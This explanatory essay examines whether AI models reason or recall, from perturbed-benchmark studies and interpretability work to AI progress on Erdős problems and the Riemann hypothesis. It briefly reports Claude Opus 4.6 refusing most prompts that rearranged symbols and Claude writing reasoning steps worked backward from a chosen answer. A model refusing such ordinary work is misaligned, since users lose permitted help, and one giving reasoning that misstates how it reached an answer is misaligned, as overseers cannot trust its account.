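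The two reasoning models at the top of the table lost almost nothing when the old method still worked, so they had not simply stored answers, but they lost 13 to 16 points when it failed. Some of that loss came from difficulty, since the students deliberately made these versions harder. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors on problems that a model had solved in an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or assumptions. If this small sample is representative, misapplied methods lowered o1-mini's score by about 8 points out of 100. That is a real weakness, but o1-mini still scored 78.5%, and a model that depended on matching old patterns should have done far worse.

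The round-table problem is consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the version with the changed condition in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. Showing a model the original problem with its solution could make such mistakes more likely. Solved examples that closely matched the task had helped with the obscure programming languages, presumably because the old pattern still applied there.

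Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a short program that tries every possibility solves many of the problems. For the round-table problem, the program would check 720 ordered choices of speakers and count the 20 that qualify. Such a program doesn't depend on recognizing the problem, so a model that can write and run one can get around this weakness. Most published results for newer models are for milder changes, so it is hard to say how much of the weakness remains without code.

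### Common and rare versions of one task

Familiarity can also matter when the method is the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared common and rare versions of simple tasks. One common version was rot-13, a code that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". People on the web have long used it to hide spoilers and the ends of jokes. Moving each letter two places, which gives "jgnnq", is no harder, but hardly anyone does it.

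The models of the time did better on the common versions. A system that had fully learned the rule "move each letter by n places" would do equally well for any n, so the difference reflects how often each version appeared in training. McCoy and colleagues still thought it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word could decode rot-13 at all.

Strong models still do worse when problems are presented strangely, though often not by much. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of mathematics problems. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by far more for open models. In one layout, called Snake, Gemini solved 99% of a set of competition problems when the text ran horizontally and 65% when the same text ran vertically. The open model Qwen3 fell from 16% to about 1%. Vertical text is rare, but it is also hard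 to read for a system that receives characters row by row, and that difficulty may explain more of the drop than rarity does.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Refusals count as wrong answers but don't show whether the model could have solved the problems, so the loss may not reflect dependence on familiar text.

Typing errors also lower scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced them at a rate of 10%. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points on average when it reasoned before answering, more than any other leading system tested, and scores fell more on GSM8K than on the other tasks. A misspelled word reaches the model as an unusual string of tokens, so the drop reflects a kind of dependence on familiar text. It has little to do with remembering the answer, since the problem is unchanged.

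### Easy questions that models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, combines small changes to questions with repetition of the same question. It contains 544 new questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The test therefore favors questions that models find hard, and scores on ordinary easy questions should be higher.

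Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get every variant in a family right repeatedly, they averaged 86%. The weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison scored 18.6%.

The fall from about 97% to 86% is smaller than random errors would cause. If a model made errors at random 3% of the time and had just two tries at each of four variants, it would get all eight right only 0.97⁸ = 78% of the time. The top models did better than that under a stricter rule, so their errors must cluster in particular families.

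Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the exam's questions include a picture and that visual errors account for 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

The repetition argument does not explain these results well. Counting mugs is about as familiar as a task can be, so if success came from familiarity, the models should not have made errors there. They also got nearly all of these particular questions right on a single try, though they had not seen them before. Someone defending the argument would have to claim that the methods were familiar, which is probably true, and that the models could not always apply them to what was in the picture.

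### Which training documents matter

Experiments with altered problems show only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the training documents that influenced a model's answers.

The ideal way to measure a document's influence on an answer would be to retrain the model with that document given slightly more weight and see how much more likely the answer became. Formally, the influence is the derivative of log p(answer) with respect to the document's weight, ε. Retraining a large model for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the derivative. Roughly, they work out how the extra weight would shift the model's parameters and whether that shift would make the answer more likely.

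Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question relied on a largely different set of documents. For the mathematical questions, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. Many of them showed how to do that kind of calculation, in formulas or code, and a document that influenced the answer to one question tended to have a similar influence on answers to others of the same type.

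This is what we would expect if models learn a method that repeats across documents. For example, the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has slope (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3. A page that explains the formula helps with this line and every other, while a page that gives the height of a mountain helps only with the question of that mountain's height. To answer slope questions by recall alone, a model would need a separate page for each question. The study covered only a sample of the training documents, so some answers may have been in the rest. But the same sample contained the answers to many of the factual questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference.

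### Inside an addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that respond to something recognizable, and then traced how one feature affects another.

The model uses one group of features to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, rather than carrying digits as children learn to. The second group includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favors answers ending in 5. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out 95.

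The feature for 6 and 9 also helps the model when nobody has asked for a sum, such as when it predicts the year in a citation, which follows from adding two other numbers, or fills in values in a spreadsheet. A model that stored whole sums as text, such as "36+59=95", would not be expected to use the same feature in a list of references.

The model still does some memorizing, but of small, reusable parts. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, while a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000. Each entry in the smaller table also comes up about 100 times as often, so the model is more likely to learn it. This fits Chollet's picture of a database of small programs fairly well. The model learned the parts through repetition and can use them on sums it has never seen.

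The company Goodfire found another case of reuse in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* reports that when the model is asked which month comes six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February. The model does this sum internally, before it writes anything, rather than counting through the calendar or remembering the answer.

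Both findings concern very easy calculations, so they don't establish that a model assembles a long proof in the same way. Researchers also can't settle that by reading the steps a model writes down. In one mathematical example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude started from the number the calculation should end with and then produced steps that led to it.

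## Erdős's open problems

The experiments with altered problems all used questions that people could already answer. An unsolved problem is a stricter test, since the training data should contain no solution for a model to recall. Many of the unsolved problems people have given AI come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. He often offered prizes for solutions, from $10 to thousands of dollars for the problems he thought hardest or most important.

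Erdős's problems were scattered over papers and letters until 2023, when Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website for his own use. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where professional and amateur mathematicians began working on them together. When Quanta Magazine published *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. The open problems gave AI companies hundreds of test questions that came without solutions.

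### Open or only forgotten

In practice, "open" on the list means that Bloom and his readers don't know of a solution, though one may exist. A forgotten solution may well be in a model's training data, in which case a correct answer is little evidence of the model's ability to reason.

Problems on the list of Erdős's open problems quite often turn out to have been solved already. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to 10 problems that the list did not mark as solved. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

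The most embarrassing case was Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. The model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

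The model may have reproduced an argument from its training data or worked out a new one. Nobody can tell which from the proof alone, so the case isn't evidence either way. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, call the danger of the first "subconscious plagiarism".

By January 4, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Barreto checked the proof with Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic that works in Lean. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, so as far as anyone knows, the model did not copy one. It may still have reused existing methods, since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and says that it was solved with known techniques.

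Problem 1196 was more significant. It concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are sets like {2, 5, 9, 21} in which no number divides another. Price and Barreto published an AI-assisted solution in May 2026 with several established mathematicians, including Terence Tao, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a complete check of the result in Lean. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions himself. He asks a chatbot for a proof, has a fresh copy look for mistakes, and repeats this until the proof seems to work.

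### How often AI succeeds

Stories like these don't show how often the method fails. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao describes the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." To measure a success rate, researchers have to choose the problems in advance and report every result.

In January 2026, Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, tested Gemini on 700 of Erdős's problems marked "open". Gemini wrote and screened the solutions, leaving 212 candidates. Human experts graded 200 of these and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 gave a meaningful answer to the question. Most of those 13 problems already had solutions. In a revision a week later, Feng and colleagues reclassified one of their new solutions as a rediscovery, which left five. Quanta Magazine later put the count at nine old solutions and four new ones,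 or about 0.6% of the 700 problems. Feng and colleagues concluded that the 13 problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

A different DeepMind team avoided most of the human grading by having its system write proofs in Lean (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). A language model drafts a proof and marks each gap with the word "sorry". Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the draft until Lean accepts a proof with no gaps. The team ran the system on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers and DeepMind staff had written in Lean by then. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

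Problem 125, open since 1996, illustrates the proofs. Take all sums of different powers of 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and all sums of different powers of 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on), and add any number from the first list to any number from the second. This produces every whole number up to 61, but not 62 or 63. The powers of 3 below 81 add up to 40 and the powers of 4 below 64 add up to 21, so no sum falls between 61 and 64. A similar gap opens wherever a power of 3 comes close to a power of 4. By using such near coincidences repeatedly, the system proved that for some very large N, the sums make up as small a share of the numbers up to N as anyone likes. Number theorists know both the near coincidences and the repeated step well, but combining them for this problem was new.

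A simpler version of the system, which only alternated between writing and checking, later solved the same nine problems. Smaller language models in the same loop solved none, although Lean checked their work just as strictly, so a good checker is evidently not enough. When the full system failed, it had often left the whole difficulty in one unproved statement or attributed nonexistent theorems to the literature.

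The count of nine slightly overstates the result. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. The others were variants, parts of a problem, or questions whose wording was open to interpretation.

### An unusually convenient list

Erdős's problems also suit AI better than most mathematics. They come mainly from number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) and graph theory (the study of networks), where language models have done best so far. The statements are short and need few specialized definitions, so they are relatively easy to write in Lean, and Lean's library of proved results covers these fields well. The problems range from neglected curiosities to some of the most famous questions in their fields, so a system of almost any strength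 has a chance of solving something.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, notes that human mathematicians pick a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best results AI had found on its own by May 2026 came from working through entire lists. He also thinks it is unusual for a well-known open problem to need only a clever argument and no new theory. The success rate on Erdős's list is therefore a poor guide to fields such as algebraic geometry, where much of the work is building theory.

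Bloom used to criticize people who treated his list as a measure of AI progress, because many of the solved problems had been forgotten and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he picked in advance 68 conjectures that he judged to be among the hardest and most interesting still open. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

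| Test | Attempted | New solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, January 2026 | 700 "open" problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, May 2026 | 353 statements in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026 | 68 hard conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |

The last set was much harder than the first two, so progress between January and September was probably a good deal faster than the rise from 0.6% to 2.9% suggests.

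With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68 problems, for over $220,000 in all. One was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second set is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

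Repeated attempts also give some evidence against copying. Astra disproved Problem 74 in all six attempts and proved Problem 126 in all four, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each problem. A model reproducing one forgotten paper would probably give the same argument every time.

### The unit distance problem

Before that test, AI had solved one of Erdős's best-known problems. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ten points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give nine pairs. A 10 × 10 grid with the same spacing gives 180, nine from each of its ten rows and ten columns.

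Erdős got more pairs of points at distance 1 by choosing a longer distance in the grid and then shrinking the grid until that distance is 1. In a large grid, a point away from the edges has four neighbors at distance 1 but eight at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and a step can go one across and two up, two across and one down, and so on. It has 16 neighbors at distance √65, because 65 = 5 × 13 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1² + 8² and 4² + 7²), and 32 at distance √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of neighbors, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger.

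The best compromise gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Most experts believed the conjecture, though the best proven upper limit, dating from 1984, was about n^(4/3).

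On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model had found, for a fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large n, arrangements of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly 1 apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified version of the proof and comments by nine mathematicians.

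The proof builds on Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) can be treated as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Among these numbers, 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². Adding this number to any point moves it by one unit, so a prime that splits in this way produces unit distances.

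The numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a number field, which is a number system made by adding roots of polynomial equations to the fractions. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two in this case. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose another field and use more and more primes. Will Sawin, one of the commentators, shows that this gives Erdős's own bound again for any choice of field, so the approach seems unable to improve on it. The model instead kept the set of primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree.

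In outline, the simplified proof goes as follows:

1. Take one prime, such as 101, and a field of degree 2f in which it splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors, like 2 + i and 2 − i. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations, and allowing repeated factors gives far more.
2. Dividing a combination by its mirror image ought to give a number of length 1. The trouble is that in most fields the factors are not numbers but infinite sets of numbers, called ideals, and a combination of ideals need not correspond to any single number.
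3. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes. If there are many more combinations than classes, some class must contain a great many combinations, and comparing those with one another gives genuine numbers of length 1.
4. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 supplies an infinite sequence of fields in which the number of classes grows slowly enough for this to work.
5. A number in such a field corresponds to a point in a space of 2f dimensions. Take all the points of a lattice inside a box in that space and project them onto the plane.

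Shifting a point by one of the length-1 numbers moves it only slightly compared with the size of the box, so many shifted points are still inside. Suppose there are n = C^f points and each has, on average, g^f partners at distance 1, where C and g are constants greater than 1. The number of pairs is n × g^f/2. Since g^f = n^ε with ε = log g/log C, this equals n^(1+ε)/2, and ε stays the same as f grows, which the conjecture ruled out.

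In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, far too small to matter for any set of points a person could draw. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that Sawin soon raised it to about 0.014.

### What the mathematicians said

When Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, first heard the news, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof, "which came as a big relief." A proof would have seemed to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he wasn't claiming that this had happened. Even so, he wrote that if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*,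 a leading journal, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation."

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and left academia for a job at OpenAI, would also have accepted it for any journal. He had briefly looked for a counterexample himself and considered letting the degree grow, but he found this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. He suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can work through a confusing construction for longer without being overwhelmed.

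According to Bloom, to find the counterexample a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something nearly everyone believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough of a specialized theory to see that the right fields exist. Hardly anybody met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood, another commentator, believes that a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one. Without the model's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

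Aaronson points out that outsiders hear much less about the model's failures on other problems OpenAI gave it, so this case, like similar ones, is limited evidence about AI's reliability.

### From distances to sums and products

The counterexample soon led to another result, this time mostly by people. Adding every pair of numbers from 1 to 5, including each number with itself, gives only 9 different sums from 15 pairs, while multiplying the same pairs gives 14 different products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} instead gives 15 sums and 9 products. The sum-product conjecture, which Erdős first published in 1976, holds that no large set can keep both counts small. Under the conjecture, the larger count for a set of k numbers must be close to k², meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, it exceeds k^(2−ε) once k is large enough.

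Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, disproved this for real numbers. They constructed arbitrarily large sets for which both counts stay below k^(2−c), where c is a fixed number above zero. Their sets come from number fields of growing degree, and they say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try this. They multiply a box of the field's whole numbers, which have few different sums, by a box of its units, which have few different products. (A unit is a whole number of the field whose reciprocal is also one, as 2 + √3 is, because (2 + √3)(2 − √3) = 1.)

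Bloom and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested one short lemma that replaced a more complicated result. Almost all the other ideas were their own. The conjecture remains open for ordinary whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest.

### A new idea or a new combination

There is a strong case for calling the unit distance proof recombination, because nearly every ingredient was already in the literature. Number theorists had used infinite sequences of fields since the 1960s, and others had applied them to error-correcting codes and sphere packing. A well-known paper by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh contains an argument much like the proof's argument about classes of ideals. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's own.

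Gowers proposes roughly measuring how far a proof is from what experts already know by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let them reconstruct it. Here the hints might begin with looking for a counterexample, then generalizing the standard grid, and then trying fields of increasing degree. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, but thinks it would be quite a bit longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture about the number of different distances among n points.

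The other reading is that the model had a new idea, and that every new idea looks like a combination of old ones afterward. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thinks the proof shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas." Holding the primes fixed while the degree grows was a change of approach to this problem. Tsimerman knew the ingredients and had thought of letting the degree grow, but he did not pursue it. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. The idea also helped other people disprove a second famous conjecture within weeks.

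On balance, the proof is better described as recombination. It introduces no definition or theory that number theorists lacked, and its main novelty is to apply their tools to a problem in geometry. But by the same standard, the sum-product paper, which four mathematicians wrote, is also recombination. The geometry proof also refutes one version of the repetition argument, that AI can't combine known methods in new ways. There was no existing solution to copy, and the combination was unfamiliar enough that specialists had missed it for 80 years.

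The solution does not refute the version of the argument about new concepts, because the problem turned out not to need one. Gowers did not expect that defense to last. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The five problems that Astra later resolved include the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a 1962 question about networks, although Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof as surprisingly short.

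## Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures

The unit distance problem did not need a new concept, but mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis might. In a March 2026 interview, Terence Tao said that a proof would surely take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In November, a mathematician and an AI model proved the hypothesis. This is one of the best tests of the claim that AI can't come up with new concepts, because an expert had said what kind of novelty he expected before anyone had a proof.

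### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 primes between 1 and 100, but only 16 between 1,000 and 1,100. Near a large number x, about one in every log x numbers is prime. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of 78,627 primes below a million, which is 129 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can become.

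In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for each prime p, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s = a + bi and showed that its zeros, the values of s for which ζ(s) = 0, determine the error. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which have little effect on the error, every zero has a real part a between 0 and 1, a region called the critical strip. Each zero in the strip adds a wave to the error, with a height that grows roughly like xᵃ.

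The hypothesis is that every zero in the strip has a = 1/2 and so lies on the critical line down the middle. If it is true, the error never gets much larger than √x, which is 10⁸ when x is 10¹⁶. Any zeros off the line would come in mirrored pairs, so a zero with a = 0.1 would have a partner with a = 0.9, whose wave would eventually be far larger than √x.

### August: more zeros on the line

One way to make partial progress is to prove that at least a certain share of the zeros lie on the line. Over several decades, mathematicians had raised the proven share to 41.6%. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

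Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas against known zeros and refereed each other's work. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". The attempt did not settle the hypothesis, but it produced the new bound.

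Claude used results that were already published. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but they assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, worked out how to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

A list of positive and negative numbers shows roughly how the combination works. If the numbers add up to S, which is above zero, and their squares add up to Q, then at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive. For 3, 2, 1 and −1, S is 5 and Q is 15, so S²/Q is about 1.67 and at least two of the numbers must be positive. This conclusion requires only the two totals, not the individual numbers. In Claude's proof, zeros on the line correspond to positive directions of a certain quadratic form (an expression like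 x² + 3xy − y²), zeros off the line correspond to negative directions, and the totals come from the primes.

Anthropic says the decisive step was having the "courage" to treat both kinds of zeros together in one space. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, saw a "new real idea" in the proof. The proof can still be called recombination, since the idea was a way to combine published results. Specialists also understood it quickly. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) lists a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård from October.

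Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. A single zero off the critical line would refute the hypothesis, so even a proof that at least 99.9% of zeros lie on the line would not have established it.

### October: part of the strip is empty

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed number c below 1. On October 6, OpenAI released a 199-page proof, produced by an internal model, that c = 7/8 works. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), mathematicians could previously rule out only a sliver at the edge of the strip, and that sliver gets narrower higher up. Because zeros off the line come in mirrored pairs, the proof also rules out real parts below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

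The error in the prime count is then at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶ this is 10¹⁴, still a million times the limit under the full hypothesis. But the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that the weaker hypothesis already implies the vast majority of the full one's consequences.

The most detailed account of the October proofs is by Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey that used AI to read 38 of them and search the literature for precedents. In simplified form, the quasi-Riemann proof goes as follows:

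1. Give each whole number n the value μ(n), which is 0 if a prime divides n more than once, 1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes, and −1 if that number is odd. So μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. If the running total of these values grows no faster than about x^(7/8), there are no zeros to the right of 7/8.
2. Make this total one member of a large family. For each number u, multiply every μ(n) by a sixth root of 1 that depends on n and u. When u is a sixth power, the multiplier is nearly always 1, so the family contains many near copies of the original total. A limit on the whole family is therefore also a limit on the original.
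3. Transform the family so that cubic Gauss sums, which are certain sums of roots of 1, replace μ and the multipliers. These sums are also the coefficients of a function from the 1970s, the cubic theta function. A symmetry of that function turns the family into one whose multipliers are only 1 and −1.
4. Apply a known inequality to the simpler family, where it is much more effective.

All of these tools already existed. Xie found no earlier use of the symmetry in step 3 to limit sums of μ, and graded the proof as a combination, "leaning new". Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

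Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving this result without also proving the full hypothesis. The proof is thus another case of recombination. But if specialists can be wrong about which problems need new concepts, then doubting that AI can produce such concepts doesn't let anyone predict which problems it won't solve.

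The combination was new in October, and by November others had followed and varied it. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), also from October, used one of OpenAI's public models to help search for better bounds and lowered the limit to below 7/8. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), from November, gives a shorter argument that replaces cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones and reaches the much weaker limit of 599/600. A person had the idea for it, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the person then improved that proof.

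### November: the whole hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, unusually, the announcement came with no paper, only source code in Lean. The code has 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Few people had expected the announcement, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof.

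Most of what outsiders know about the ideas behind the proof comes from a short statement by Alpöge, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says the proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system.

Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions. The method's strength comes from these repeats, called multiplicity. A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, but ordinary whole numbers have no derivative, so nobody could simply carry the method over to the original Riemann hypothesis.

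Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and that he steered Claude to the real setting that resembled it. He calls one of the ideas "new and shocking", but it is unclear from his account whether he or Claude found it.

The toy setting led them to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. A long chain of lifts would replace multiplicity, with each lift acting like one repeat. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments as Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

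Alpöge also admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in those last steps, so his account of them partly paraphrases Claude's summary. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI's release included a determinant based on Stepanov's method, to November 16. Because the work drew on a published result by OpenAI's model, a specialist's plan and Claude's suggestions, it is much weaker evidence than the August result of what a model can do without an expert to guide it.

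The proof contains a new connection of the kind Tao expected, between Stepanov's method and theta lifts. It may also contain a new type of mathematics, but Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

### A new construction in the Unique Games proof

The best evidence that AI has produced a new concept comes from theoretical computer science. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

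The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each unknown takes a value from 0 to 4 and each clue fixes the difference between two unknowns, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 4. Suppose the clues are that b is one more than a, c is one more than b, and a is one more than c. Following the clues from a back to a adds 3, but returning to the same value requires adding a multiple of 5, so at most two of the three clues can be true. These puzzles are called "unique" because once one unknown in a clue has a value, only one value fits the other.

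If all the clues can be true together, the puzzle is easy, since a solver can try each value for one unknown and follow the clues from there. The conjecture is about puzzles in which nearly all the clues can be true together. According to the conjecture, for any small positive numbers ε and δ, if the unknowns have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where a share of at least 1 − ε of the clues can be true from one where at most δ can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If ε and δ are both 0.01, no efficient method would be able to tell a puzzle where at least 99% of the clues can be true from one where at most 1% can, unless all those other problems can be solved efficiently too.

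The word "games" refers to another way of describing such puzzles, which *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) explains for a broader class. A verifier picks a clue and asks one player, Alice, for the value of the first unknown and another, Bob, for the value of the second. They win if their answers fit the clue. Alice and Bob can't communicate once they have their questions. Their best chance of winning equals the largest share of clues that can be true together.

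The conjecture has many consequences for practical optimization. Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that it implies that, for a whole range of problems, even slightly beating one of the main approximation methods is NP-hard. One example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

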